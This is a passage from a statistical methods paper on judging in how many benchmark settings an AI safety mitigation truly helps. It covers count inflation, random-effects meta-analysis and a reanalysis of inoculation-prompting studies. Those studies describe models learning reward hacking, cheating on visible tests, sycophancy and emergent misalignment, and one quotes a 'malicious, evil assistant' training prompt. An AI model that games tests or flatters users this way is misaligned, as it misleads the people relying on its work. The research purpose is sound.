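These correlations describe real differences between models, not shared chance errors, so they do not make the p-values dependent or Fisher's function invalid. But they affect how informative a count is. If four of six benchmarks measure refusal strictness, a greater tendency to refuse can improve all four. "At least four of six" is then true but may describe a single improvement measured four times. The same change would probably worsen results on OR-Bench-Hard, so a list should include tests of wrongful refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make a similar criticism of unweighted averages,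 which give extra weight to behaviour that several benchmarks measure.

The three factors are tentative. One standard method for choosing the number of factors selected two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching text strings, so their shared factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Benchmark labels are a poor guide to the groups, since Do-Not-Answer is nominally a test of harmful requests but shares a factor with TruthfulQA.

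A more basic limitation is that the correlations come from comparing different models, while a mitigation changes one model. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores may move together across models because developers who train for one kind of refusal also train for the other. An input filter that detects only one style of request could still improve the score on one benchmark and leave the other unchanged. Correlations between score changes across many mitigations would be better evidence for grouping the benchmarks.

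Conversely, one benchmark may measure several abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single ability could predict which HarmBench questions each of 81 AI models would pass, using results from HELM Safety, a suite of five safety benchmarks. The best statistical model with a single ability had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322 on held-out answers. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reduced this to 0.258. Seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's subject areas, gave 0.255. An analyst could therefore reasonably argue for treating HarmBench as one setting, three or seven.

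### Ways to inflate the count

This freedom makes it easy to report an impressive count without making a false statement or using an invalid p-value. The table shows the lower bound from Fisher's function for the three invented mitigations after three changes to the list. A has six positive results of varying size, B has one very large improvement and five zeros, and C has four clear improvements and two clear declines.

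| List of settings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Setting 1 split into five | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Four easy wins added | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Settings 5 and 6 left out | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

If setting 1 is split into five equal parts and each shows the same improvement as the whole, the standard error for each part is about 4.5 points instead of 2. B's improvement of 23.7 points is still highly significant in every part, so B, which helped on only one benchmark, can now be shown to work in at least half of its settings. Splitting also reduces statistical power somewhat, so C gains less, and the share of settings in which it is proven to work falls from two-thirds to 60 percent.

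Splitting a benchmark into several settings is sometimes legitimate. Bogomolov and Heller note that researchers can look for replication within one study by dividing the data by important characteristics, such as age or ethnicity. Dividing HarmBench by type of request could similarly support a claim about types of request. But the developer should choose the division beforehand, apply the same rule to every benchmark and describe the results as coming from parts of a benchmark.

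A developer can raise the share of settings shown to have improved by adding easy wins, which are evaluations where the mitigation is almost certain to help, for instance because the prompts resemble the training examples. Suppose the developer adds *k* of these, with p-values close to zero. The test of "at least *r* + *k* of *n* + *k*" discards the *k* new p-values along with those discarded in the original test of "at least *r* of *n*". The remaining p-values are the same in both tests, so the lower bound on how many settings improved and the total number of settings both rise by *k*. With enough easy wins, the share can get as close to 100 percent as the developer likes.

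However, the number of settings not shown to have improved stays at two for A and five for B, no matter how many easy wins the developer adds. Readers should look at this number as well as the share.

In HELM Safety, models passed 92 to 94 percent of the items in three other datasets on harmful requests. Adding datasets like these raises an average safety score, but it does not help a developer inflate the number of settings where a mitigation works, because the baseline fails too rarely for an improvement to show.

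*Leaving out failures.* If the developer leaves out C's two declines, it can claim an improvement in all four remaining settings. But dropping settings because of their results invalidates the error guarantee. Suppose a useless mitigation goes through 12 independent evaluations, and the developer reports only the best six. Fisher's function will then support an improvement in at least one of them 38 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent.

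### When results may be missing

Readers of a published result often can't tell how many evaluations the developer ran. Medical research has the same problem, because journals are more likely to publish significant findings. Bogomolov and Heller describe how to correct for this by keeping only the p-values of at most 0.05, multiplying each by 20, and running the partial conjunction test on the results.

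If the mitigation has no effect in a setting and we see the p-value only when it is at most 0.05, that p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05. Multiplying it by 20 gives a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as an ordinary p-value would be, so the number of hidden results no longer matters.

Three of A's p-values are below 0.05, and the correction raises them from 0.0001, 0.004 and 0.020 to about 0.002, 0.08 and 0.40. Fisher's function then gives a p-value of 0.004 for at least one improved setting and 0.14 for at least two, so the lower bound falls from four settings to one. The other three combining functions also give one. Settings 4 and 5, which supplied much of the evidence for a fourth improvement, no longer contribute anything.

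If a mitigation is useless, about three of 60 independent evaluations will have p-values below 0.05 by luck. A developer who published only those three could claim an improvement in all of them, since even the largest p-value is below 0.05. The correction brings the probability of any false claim back to at most 5 percent.

The correction assumes that the developer hid only p-values above 0.05. If the developer published only p-values below 0.01, the multiplier would have to be 100. The correction also fails if the developer ran several versions of each evaluation and reported the best one.

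A reader who knows the full list can be less conservative and give each missing result a p-value of 1. This is valid because a p-value cannot exceed 1, so the replacement cannot strengthen the evidence. Suppose A's developer had announced ten evaluations and reported six. Fisher's function then gives 0.023 for "at least two of ten" and 0.19 for "at least three". The bound is two, compared with one when the length of the list is unknown, so developers with real improvements benefit from publishing their list in advance.

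### Counting by trait

To avoid counting one improvement several times, an analyst can group the benchmarks by trait, compute one p-value for each trait and run the test on those. Suppose A's settings 1 to 4 all test refusal of harmful requests, setting 5 tests truthfulness and setting 6 tests wrongful refusals. The average improvement over the first four is about 5 points with a standard error of 1, so the p-value for refusal is about 3 in 10 million. The p-values for the other two traits are still 0.08 and 0.31. Fisher's function gives 0.12 for "at least two of three traits", so the lower bound is now one of three traits instead of four of six benchmarks.

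The result depends strongly on how the settings are grouped. If settings 1 and 4 measured one trait, 2 and 5 another, and 3 and 6 a third, the p-values would be 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.04, and A could claim all three traits. Trying several groupings and keeping the best creates the same problem as picking the settings after seeing the results. Averaging within a trait can also let a large improvement on one benchmark hide a lack of improvement on the others, as setting 1 does for B. Using the largest p-value in each group would prevent this, because it requires every benchmark for the trait to improve.

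In the factor analysis, tests of harmful and harmless requests fall at opposite ends of one trait, but a developer wants improvement on both. Averaging them could hide a large shift towards refusing everything, so it is better to keep them separate, and to require a non-inferiority test on harmless requests when the aim is to increase refusals of harmful ones.

The ordinary count also gives some information about traits, without new p-values. If the largest group contains *g* benchmarks, an improvement in more than *g* benchmarks must involve at least two traits. The eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fall into groups of four, two and two, so a lower bound of five would show that at least two traits improved, and a lower bound of seven would show that all three did. In the first grouping of A's settings, the largest group has four benchmarks, so A's bound of four is one too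 low to establish a second trait.

Even distinct traits may not deserve equal weight. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by how common that type is in real conversations. With their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, unrefused self-harm requests would make up about 1 in 100,000 queries, and unrefused sexual requests about 900 in 100,000. (Their table prints a lower number for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula.) Severity matters too, since one failure on self-harm may do far more damage than one on sexual content.

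A developer can assign each setting a weight before the evaluations, then add up the weights of the settings that Holm's procedure identifies as improved. With 95 percent confidence, all of these settings improved, so the total is a lower bound on the weight of all the improved settings. For A, the procedure identifies settings 1 and 2. If they represent 10 and 5 percent of expected use, the developer can claim an improvement in settings that cover at least 15 percent of expected use.

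### Fixing the list in advance

Most of these problems disappear if the developer publishes a plan before running the evaluations. The plan should name the models, the benchmarks and their versions, the answer format, the scoring rule and the direction that counts as better. It should also state how the analyst will group or split benchmarks, which combining function the test will use, and how the analyst will handle an evaluation that breaks or turns out to have no room for improvement.

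Fixing *r* is less important, since the lower bound does not require it. A developer needs a specific *r* when a decision depends on it, such as a rule that a mitigation must work in at least five of eight settings before release. The size of the largest trait group is a sensible guide for choosing *r*, because a mitigation that works in more settings than that must work for more than one trait.

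Researchers in medicine and psychology often register such plans publicly, but Gringras calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The scaffolding study shows both the value and the limits of registration. Gringras registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules and a list of 29 analytic choices that could affect the results. But the registered sycophancy questions turned out to be about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models, and did not test sycophancy.

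Gringras added a real sycophancy benchmark in an addendum, kept the original questions as a non-safety control, and published a table of deviations from the plan. A reader could use such a record to recompute the bound on the number of improved settings with the original list.

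## What a random-effects average says about the same results

Meta-analysts usually want to know how large an effect is and what to expect in new settings. A count of improved settings provides neither, so they use a *random-effects model*, which provides both by treating the true effects in the tested settings as draws from one distribution.

### Fixed effects and random effects

The plain average used so far comes from a *fixed-effect model*. In its usual form, the model assumes that the mitigation has the same true effect μ in every setting, so the measured improvements *Y*ᵢ differ only through sampling error. It weights each setting by the inverse of its squared standard error σᵢ:

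$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum w_iY_i}{\sum w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

Mitigations A and B have a standard error of 2 points in every setting, so this is the ordinary average. It is 3.95 points for both, or 4.8 standard errors above zero. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, that one can also interpret the result without assuming equal effects, as the average effect in the settings tested. Under that interpretation, B's average is correct for the six settings.

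The random-effects model lets the true effect θᵢ vary between settings:

$$Y_i\sim N(\theta_i,\sigma_i^2),\qquad \theta_i\sim N(\mu,\tau^2)$$

Here μ is the average true effect over all the settings the developer might have tested, and τ is the standard deviation of those effects. Six other settings would have given a different average, so the model adds τ² to the variance of each result, and the weights become 1/(σᵢ² + τ²).

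### Measuring how much the settings differ

Cochran's *Q* adds up the squared distances between the results and the fixed-effect average, each divided by the squared standard error. If the true effects were all equal, *Q* would be about *n* − 1. The *I*² statistic is the share of the observed variation that sampling error does not explain:

$$Q=\sum w_i(Y_i-\hat\mu)^2,\qquad I^2=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{n-1}{Q}\right)$$

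The DerSimonian–Laird method estimates τ² from *Q*. When all standard errors are equal, the estimate is the variance of the results minus the sampling variance. For A, this is 4.9 − 4 = 0.9, and for B, it is 93.6 − 4 = 89.6. The table also includes mitigation C, which improved four settings by 8 points and worsened two by 6.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement, in points | 3.95 | 3.95 | 3.33 |
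| Fixed-effect standard error | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| *Q* (about 5 if all effects are equal) | 6.1 | 117 | 65 |
| *I*² | 18% | 96% | 92% |
| Estimated τ, in points | 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| Random-effects standard error | 0.90 | 3.95 | 2.95 |
| Average divided by that standard error | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Under the random-effects model, A's average is still clearly above zero, but B's is not. A competent meta-analyst would not have mistaken B for A, and the high *I*² alone would have been reason to check the individual results. The case for the partial conjunction test therefore can't depend on averages always hiding mitigations like B.

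*I*² depends on the precision of the evaluations as well as on how much the effects vary. If A's standard errors fell from 2 points to 1 and τ stayed the same, *I*² would rise from 18 to 47 percent. *I*² is also very imprecise with six settings. A 95 percent confidence interval for A's τ runs from 0 to about 5 points, which corresponds to an *I*² from 0 to 86 percent. For this reason, Deeks and colleagues warn against using simple thresholds to diagnose heterogeneity (differences between the true effects).

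### Where the average and the count disagree

B and C look almost the same under the random-effects model, although C improved four settings and B only one. The partial conjunction test gives a lower bound of four improved settings for C and one for B. Variation of any kind affects the random-effects model, so a developer can't tell from a low score whether a mitigation rarely works or works often and sometimes backfires.

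B's score is 1.0 because, when all standard errors are equal, one large improvement and five zeros always give an average exactly one standard error above zero. Increasing the improvement from 10 points to 90 raises the average and its standard error in the same proportion.

For the same reason, a better result in one setting can weaken the evidence for an average improvement. Suppose A had improved setting 1 by 23.7 points, as B did, instead of 7.4. Its average would rise from 3.95 to 6.7 points. But that average would be 1.9 standard errors above zero instead of 4.4, and its 95 percent confidence interval would include zero. The Fisher bound would stay at four of six settings.

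With enough settings, lopsided results can also produce a random-effects average clearly above zero. If a mitigation tested in 60 settings improves ten of them by 23.7 points and does nothing in the other 50, its average is again 3.95 points, but the random-effects standard error is only 1.15, so the average is 3.4 standard errors above zero. This is correct, because a mitigation that helps a lot in a sixth of settings does help on average. But a reader who wants to know whether it works in most settings would still need *I*², the individual results or a count.

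### Predicting a new setting

A confidence interval for μ describes how well the data determine the average effect. A *prediction interval* describes where the true effect in one new setting is likely to fall, so it also has to allow for the spread between settings. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, give the most common formula:

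$$\hat\mu\pm t_{n-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+SE^2}$$

The multiplier *t* comes from the t-distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom and is 2.78 for six settings. A's 95 percent prediction interval runs from 0.3 to 7.6 points, so under the model A would probably help in a seventh setting. The partial conjunction test can't support a prediction about a new setting, because its hypotheses concern only the settings tested.

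However, the prediction depends on the choice of degrees of freedom. Deeks and colleagues use *n* − 1, which gives A an interval from 0.6 to 7.3. Both versions also treat the estimate of τ as exact. In simulations with five studies, Noma and Schwarzer found that intervals of this type contained the new effect substantially less than 95 percent of the time. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) likewise report that formulas which ignore the uncertainty in τ typically give intervals that contain the new effect less often than they should.

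Noma and Schwarzer's own method draws many plausible values of τ, then a plausible average effect for each τ, and then an effect for a new setting. For A, it gives an interval from roughly −1 to 9 points. This interval includes zero, so whether the data support a prediction of improvement in a new setting depends on which formula is used.

Two medical examples in the same paper, each with six trials, have significant average effects but different prediction intervals. Intravenous iron reduced the risk of a bad outcome in heart-failure patients by about 19 percent on average. The confidence interval excluded zero effect, but every prediction interval included it. Vitamin K antagonists, a class of drugs that prevent blood clots, reduced the odds of stroke by 63 percent on average, and every prediction interval excluded zero effect.

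B's prediction interval runs from −24.5 to 32.4 points, which suggests that B could do serious harm in a new setting, although none of its six results was negative. This happens because the normal distribution fits B's results badly. The distribution is symmetric, so one very good result makes very bad ones seem plausible too. Deeks and colleagues say that random-effects models are commonly criticized because it is hard to justify any particular distribution.

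The choice of scale is another assumption, and it affects how much the effects seem to vary. Pustejovsky (2025), in *What are we modeling?*, analysed trials of nicotine replacement for people trying to stop smoking. *I*² was 64 percent when the effect was measured as a difference in percentage points and 39 percent when it was measured as an odds ratio. The same problem arises in safety evaluations. A mitigation that always removes a quarter of bad responses lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points where the baseline is 40 percent, but by only 1 point where it is 4 percent. Its effects would look very uneven in percentage points even though the relative reduction is the same in every setting.

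Even with the right scale and distribution, a prediction only applies to new settings that resemble a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Developers choose benchmarks because they are available, easy to run or suited to the mitigation's purpose. If four of the six settings test refusal of harmful requests, the interval is mostly a prediction about a seventh test of refusal. Six settings are far too few to check the assumption, and adding settings where the mitigation easily works would raise both the average and the predicted benefit.

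### The share of effects above a threshold

A random-effects model can also estimate how often a mitigation helps. Mathur and VanderWeele, in *New metrics for meta-analyses of heterogeneous effects*, propose reporting the share of true effects above a threshold that matters in practice, and the share beyond a second threshold in the opposite direction. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the share above *q* is

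$$P(\theta>q)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu-q}{\hat\tau}\right)$$

Under the formula, the estimated share of settings that improved by more than 2 points is 98 percent for A and 58 percent for B. The estimated share that got worse by more than 2 points is 26 percent for B. Both estimates for B are far from the data, in which one setting improved and none got worse.

A later method doesn't assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution. It moves each result towards the average just enough to remove the spread caused by sampling error, then counts how many of the adjusted results exceed a threshold. For B, one of the six does. A threshold of zero would be misleading, because the adjustment turns B's five zeros into improvements of 0.08 points, and all six settings would count as improved.

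Unlike the partial conjunction bound, these shares are estimates, and they need more data than most safety evaluations provide. *Utility Functions for Conducting and Interpreting Meta-Analyses*, the manual for Mathur, Wang and VanderWeele's software, advises against reporting the shares for fewer than ten studies. In one of its examples, which has 21 replications of a psychology experiment, the estimated share of true correlations above 0.10 is 28 percent.

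With enough settings, the same approach can show how much shared bias a conclusion would withstand. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses* (2017) shows how to calculate the bias, common to all studies, that would bring the share of large effects below a chosen level. In the simplest version for A, if a judge favoured the mitigated model by 1.95 points in every setting, correcting for that bias would reduce the share of improvements above 2 points from 98 to 50 percent.

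### Treating each setting as one observation

Machine-learning researchers often compare two algorithms across datasets without using standard errors. In a widely cited 2006 paper, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Janez Demšar recommended the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* for comparing two algorithms and the Friedman test for comparing more than two. The Wilcoxon test takes the difference in performance on each dataset, ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the two algorithms are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

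All six of A's differences are positive, which would happen by chance one time in 64, so the p-value is 0.016. The usual version of the test drops exact zeros, which leaves B with one difference and a p-value of 0.5. C's p-value is 0.06. So this test also distinguishes A from B.

The Wilcoxon test does not need normally distributed effects, and one huge result can't dominate it. But it does not account for how precise each evaluation is. With six settings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.016, however many prompts the developer uses. A small p-value is evidence that the mitigation tends to help across settings of this kind, but unlike the partial conjunction test, it gives no lower bound on how many of the tested settings improved.

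### Bayesian hierarchical models

A *Bayesian hierarchical model* has the same two levels as a random-effects model, but adds a prior distribution for μ and τ. It produces a probability distribution for the effect in every setting, from which an analyst can calculate the probability that at least *r* settings improved. That probability is often closer to what a developer wants to know than a p-value is.

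The estimate for each setting is a weighted average of its own result and the overall average. If τ is 0.95 points, as estimated for A, setting 6's own result gets a weight of only 18 percent. This raises the estimated improvement there from 1.0 to 3.4 points and puts the probability that the setting improved above 99 percent. The setting's own p-value is 0.31, so nearly all of this confidence comes from the other five settings. Relying on them may be reasonable if all six are similar jailbreak tests, but not if setting 6 measures wrongful refusals.

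If τ were 5 points, which A's results don't rule out, the probability for setting 6 would be about 77 percent. With so few settings, this probability depends heavily on the prior for τ. The partial conjunction test doesn't require a prior for τ, and it doesn't use a mitigation's success in some settings as evidence that it works in another.

Several groups have used hierarchical models for benchmarks, although not to count the settings that a mitigation improved. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two models on three tasks, one of which had few questions. The bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy, −0.059 to 0.010, included zero even though there was a real difference. A hierarchical model with prior information about the tasks reduced the influence of the noisy task. *Correcting Prompt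 Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses a hierarchical model that clusters related prompts.

An analyst also has to decide which levels to treat as random. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) analyses MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and treats the subjects within each domain as interchangeable draws and the four domains, such as the humanities, as fixed. Safety analysts could similarly treat the benchmarks for one kind of harm as draws and the kinds of harm as fixed. They could then predict results on another jailbreak test without predicting anything about sycophancy.

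*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a hierarchical model to a leaderboard of nine agent benchmarks and separates the sources of uncertainty. Adding tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks, but reducing the error from differences between benchmarks requires more benchmarks. Unlimited prompts in all six settings would lower the random-effects standard error for B only from 3.95 to about 3.86 points, but would lower it for A from 0.90 to 0.39. The paper also cautions that priors can produce estimates for comparisons with little data, but cannot replace the missing data.

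### An example with 126 agents

Random-effects methods work better with many more settings. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, studied 64,380 attempts by software agents to fix bugs from a standard benchmark. The agents used 126 configurations, each combining a language model with a framework (the software that gives the model its tools and workflow). The paper treated each configuration as one study and measured how strongly a feature of the agent's behaviour, such as its error rate, was associated with success.

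The average association between error rate and success was almost zero (+0.006 on a scale from −1 to +1), but *I*² was 69 percent. Success was associated with fewer errors in 47 configurations and with more errors in 48. For the number of turns an agent took, *I*² was 91 percent, yet success was associated with fewer turns in 111 configurations and with more turns in only four. A high *I*² can therefore mean that effects differ in size or that they point in opposite directions, which is why Ma and colleagues also report how many configurations had an association in each direction.

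Those counts have no error guarantee. Ma and colleagues argue that a balanced split is direct evidence of opposite effects, however precise the estimates are. But noise alone would also produce an even split if error rate had no association with success in any configuration. The evidence for real differences comes from the *I*² of 69 percent. Even so, about one in five of the measured directions would be wrong if the effects and errors are roughly normal. A partial conjunction bound for each direction would show how many positive and how many negative associations the data establish. Bonferroni's function would be the safe choice because the configurations worked on the same 500 tasks.

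With this many configurations, Ma and colleagues could also use *meta-regression*, which tests whether characteristics of the studies explain the differences in their results. For the number of turns, the framework explained 64 percent of the variation between configurations, and the language model family explained 10 percent. With 43 frameworks, some of that 64 percent was bound to be due to chance, and randomly shuffled framework labels still explained 33 percent of the variation on average. Only seven of the 13 features they tested this way did clearly better than shuffled labels. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, which rules it out for most sets of safety evaluations.

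The 126 configurations come from a public leaderboard, where developers submit their best combinations, so even a set this large is not a random sample. The results describe much of what developers had built, but the accuracy of a prediction for a new kind of agent would still depend on how closely that agent resembled those on the leaderboard.

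## The test applied to published results on safety mitigations

Two published mitigations are useful test cases because researchers tested each in several settings. One is inoculation prompting, a training technique that two groups introduced in October 2025. The other is the set of training methods that AI agents found in the study by Chen and colleagues. None of these papers runs a partial conjunction test, so every p-value and lower bound below is a new calculation. The papers report most results only in charts, without the scores. For those results, we can calculate only the strongest conclusion the study's design could have supported.

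### Inoculation prompting

A model can learn an unwanted habit along with a useful skill from its training data. For example, a model trained on coding solutions that work only for one visible test case learns to write Python, but also to cheat. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example. The developer removes the instruction after training, and the model then shows less of the behaviour than if it had been trained on the unmodified data.

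In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The instruction's wording matters, since in one test a very similar prompt that did not mention the flaw in the training data had no protective effect.

Their main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets: code with security flaws, examples of reward hacking, and statements of unpopular tastes in art and music. For each dataset, they trained an inoculated version with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and a baseline without it, three times each. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 100 times, and a judge scored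 the answers.

These three comparisons use different training data but the same test questions and judge. A count over them can therefore show that inoculation works for several kinds of bad data, but not that it works on several evaluations.

### From three training runs to a p-value

The 95 percent intervals that Tan and colleagues give can't be converted into standard errors in the usual way, by dividing the width by 3.92. Their published code draws three values at random, with replacement, from the available results, and repeats this 2,000 times. If the code receives one misalignment rate per run, as their description implies, one draw in 27 (3.7 percent) picks the lowest run all three times. The interval leaves out only 2.5 percent of draws at each end, so it almost always runs from the lowest run to the highest. If results vary symmetrically around a centre, such a range contains the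 centre only 75 percent of the time.

The range can still give a p-value. If the bars for the two versions do not overlap, all three inoculated models did better than all three baseline models. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, and if inoculation made no difference, all 20 would be equally likely. Only one of them puts the three best models in the inoculated group, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

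Tan and colleagues report "significantly lower" misalignment with inoculation in all three settings. If that means complete separation in each, all three p-values are 0.05. The table gives the combined p-values for this case and for four runs of each version, where complete separation would give a p-value of 1/70 in each setting.

| Claim | Fisher, 3 runs | Bonferroni, 3 runs | Fisher, 4 runs | Bonferroni, 4 runs |
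|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.043 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| All 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

With three runs of each version, the Fisher bound narrowly reaches three of three settings, but the Bonferroni bound is zero and Holm's procedure identifies no settings. A fourth run of each version would raise the Bonferroni bound to three, and Holm's procedure would identify all three settings.

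Fisher's function is defensible if the claim concerns only these eight questions, because each setting has its own trained models and therefore its own random variation from training. For a claim about misaligned behaviour in general, the choice of questions is another source of chance, shared by all the settings, and the p-values don't account for it. The paper's summary states that one prompt "almost completely mitigates" emergent misalignment. This claim is about the size of the effect, so counting the settings where the prompt works can't confirm or refute it.

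### A small experiment with printed rates

One experiment does have the numbers needed for a full calculation. Tan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on answers in capitalised Spanish. They trained one version with an inoculation prompt for the Spanish and another with one for the capitals, aiming for each to learn only the other trait. They tested both versions under two system prompts, a plain one and one that asked for concise answers.

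The table lists how often each model showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. It assumes 100 responses per rate, the number used in the GPT-4.1 version of the experiment.

| Inoculated trait, system prompt | Baseline | Inoculated | Difference, in points (standard error) | One-sided p, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, plain | 1% | 35% | 34 (4.9) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Spanish, concise | 2% | 75% | 73 (4.6) | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
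| Capitals, plain | 3% | 100% | 97 (1.7) | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Capitals, concise | 0% | 96% | 96 (2.0) | 1 × 10⁻²⁹ |

The standard errors treat the two sets of responses as unpaired. The p-values come from the exact version of McNemar's test, which depends on how many prompts only the baseline succeeded on and how many only the inoculated model did. The paper gives only each model's total successes, but these totals limit what the two counts can be. In the first row, the baseline succeeded once and the inoculated model 35 times, so in the worst case the baseline alone succeeded on one prompt and the inoculated model alone on 35. The table reports the p-value for that case.

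Both Fisher's and Bonferroni's functions give p-values of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ or less for every *r*. The lower bound on the number of settings where the mitigation works is therefore four, and Holm's procedure rejects the null hypothesis in all four settings.

This is overwhelming evidence about three particular models but little evidence about the method, because each inoculated model came from a single training run and appears in two rows, and all four rows use the same baseline model.

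### Four settings and many candidate prompts

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently developed the same technique and tested it in four more varied settings:

- Coding: the training solutions pass only the visible test case, and the evaluation checks them against hidden tests too.
- Sentiment: restaurant reviews that mention ambiance are always positive in training, and the evaluation reverses this pattern.
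- Sycophancy: users always propose the right answer to a maths problem in training, and the evaluation measures how often the model agrees with a wrong one.
- Toxicity: the model learns from persuasive but abusive Reddit replies, and an automatic moderation tool scores its own replies for harassment.

The main baseline is the same training without the inoculation prompt. The paper also compares the technique with adding a safety instruction only at test time. It averages results over at least ten runs for sentiment and at least five for the others, with error bars of one standard error.

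In each setting they tried several inoculation prompts, and the choice of prompt can matter a great deal. For sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave", while prompts that asked the model to praise the user mostly failed. Anyone who picks the best prompt after seeing the results has to correct for the number of prompts tried, for example by multiplying the best prompt's p-value by that number.

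The scores appear only in charts, so the table assumes the best possible case, in which every run with the best prompt beat every baseline run. With five runs of each version, this gives a p-value of 1/252, or 0.004.

| Setting | Runs of each version | Inoculation prompts tried | Smallest possible p | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 6 | 0.000005 | 0.00003 |
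| Sycophancy | 5 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.063 |
| Toxicity | 5 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

Combining the corrected p-values gives the following results.

| Claim | Fisher | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| At least 2 of 4 | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| All 4 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

By this method, the design can show an improvement in at most three of the four settings, which Holm's procedure would identify as coding, sentiment and toxicity. Wichers and colleagues conclude that the technique reduces unwanted behaviour in all four. They may well be right, since a t-test can produce smaller p-values than a rank comparison. For sycophancy, the best prompt's average improvement would have to be about 3.7 standard errors to remain significant after correcting for 16 prompts.

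The paper also contains a way to avoid most of that correction. Prompts that draw out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tend to work better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across the settings where this could be tested. A developer can measure this without training anything, and so can choose the prompt that draws out the most in advance. This rule failed for the base model in the coding setting, where no prompt drew out any cheating. If the developer used the rule in the other three settings and corrected for four prompts in coding, the best case would be four of four settings, even with Bonferroni's function. The rule could also pick a weak prompt, since three of the prompts that drew out a lot of sycophancy did not work very well.

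Fisher's function is easier to justify here than in most sets of evaluations because the four settings have separate training runs, test prompts and scoring rules. The coding and toxicity settings start from the same base model, but this matters only if the claim extends to other models.

Inoculation also showed signs of harm. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, it made the model more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked for it. One of these, Qwen 2.5, also became more likely to comply with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test. Tan and colleagues saw slightly more compliance on the same test than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without a margin fixed in advance, that result can't rule out a harmful change.

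### Nine settings with one training run each

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first train this adapter to show the unwanted trait, then attach it to the model and keep its weights fixed while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. At deployment they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

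They tested this in nine setups with six models. Each setup has one wanted trait, such as answering in French, and one unwanted trait, such as hate speech. The natural baseline is ordinary training on the same mixed data. Five setups use 200 test responses each. The other four measure emergent misalignment, with ten responses to each of 48 questions.

The paper plots the results for each setup but does not give the numbers. Because the default is a single training run, the intervals cover only the variation between responses, and even exact numbers would support a claim only about the particular models that were trained. For the misalignment setups, Riché and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals treat all 480 responses as independent. If responses to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is 2.8 times the variance calculated under independence. An improvement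 that seems to be 3 standard errors is then 1.8, and its p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.04.

Treating each setup as a single observation avoids both problems. Suppose the adapter beat the baseline in all nine setups. If fewer than *r* of them truly improved, at least 10 − *r* did not, and each of these had at most an even chance of a favourable result. The chance that all of them were favourable is then at most (1/2)^(10 − *r*). This is 1/32 (0.03) for *r* = 5 and 1/16 (0.06) for *r* = 6, so the bound would be five of nine. In general, *n* favourable results in *n* independent settings give a bound of *n* − 4. This calculation also accounts for luck in training, because each setup has its own training run.

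If the claim is about behaviour in general, independence is doubtful because the four misalignment setups use the same 48 questions, two of them train on versions of the same extreme-sports data, and one judge model scores most of the results. Fisher's function would therefore be a poor choice for combining p-values from individual responses.

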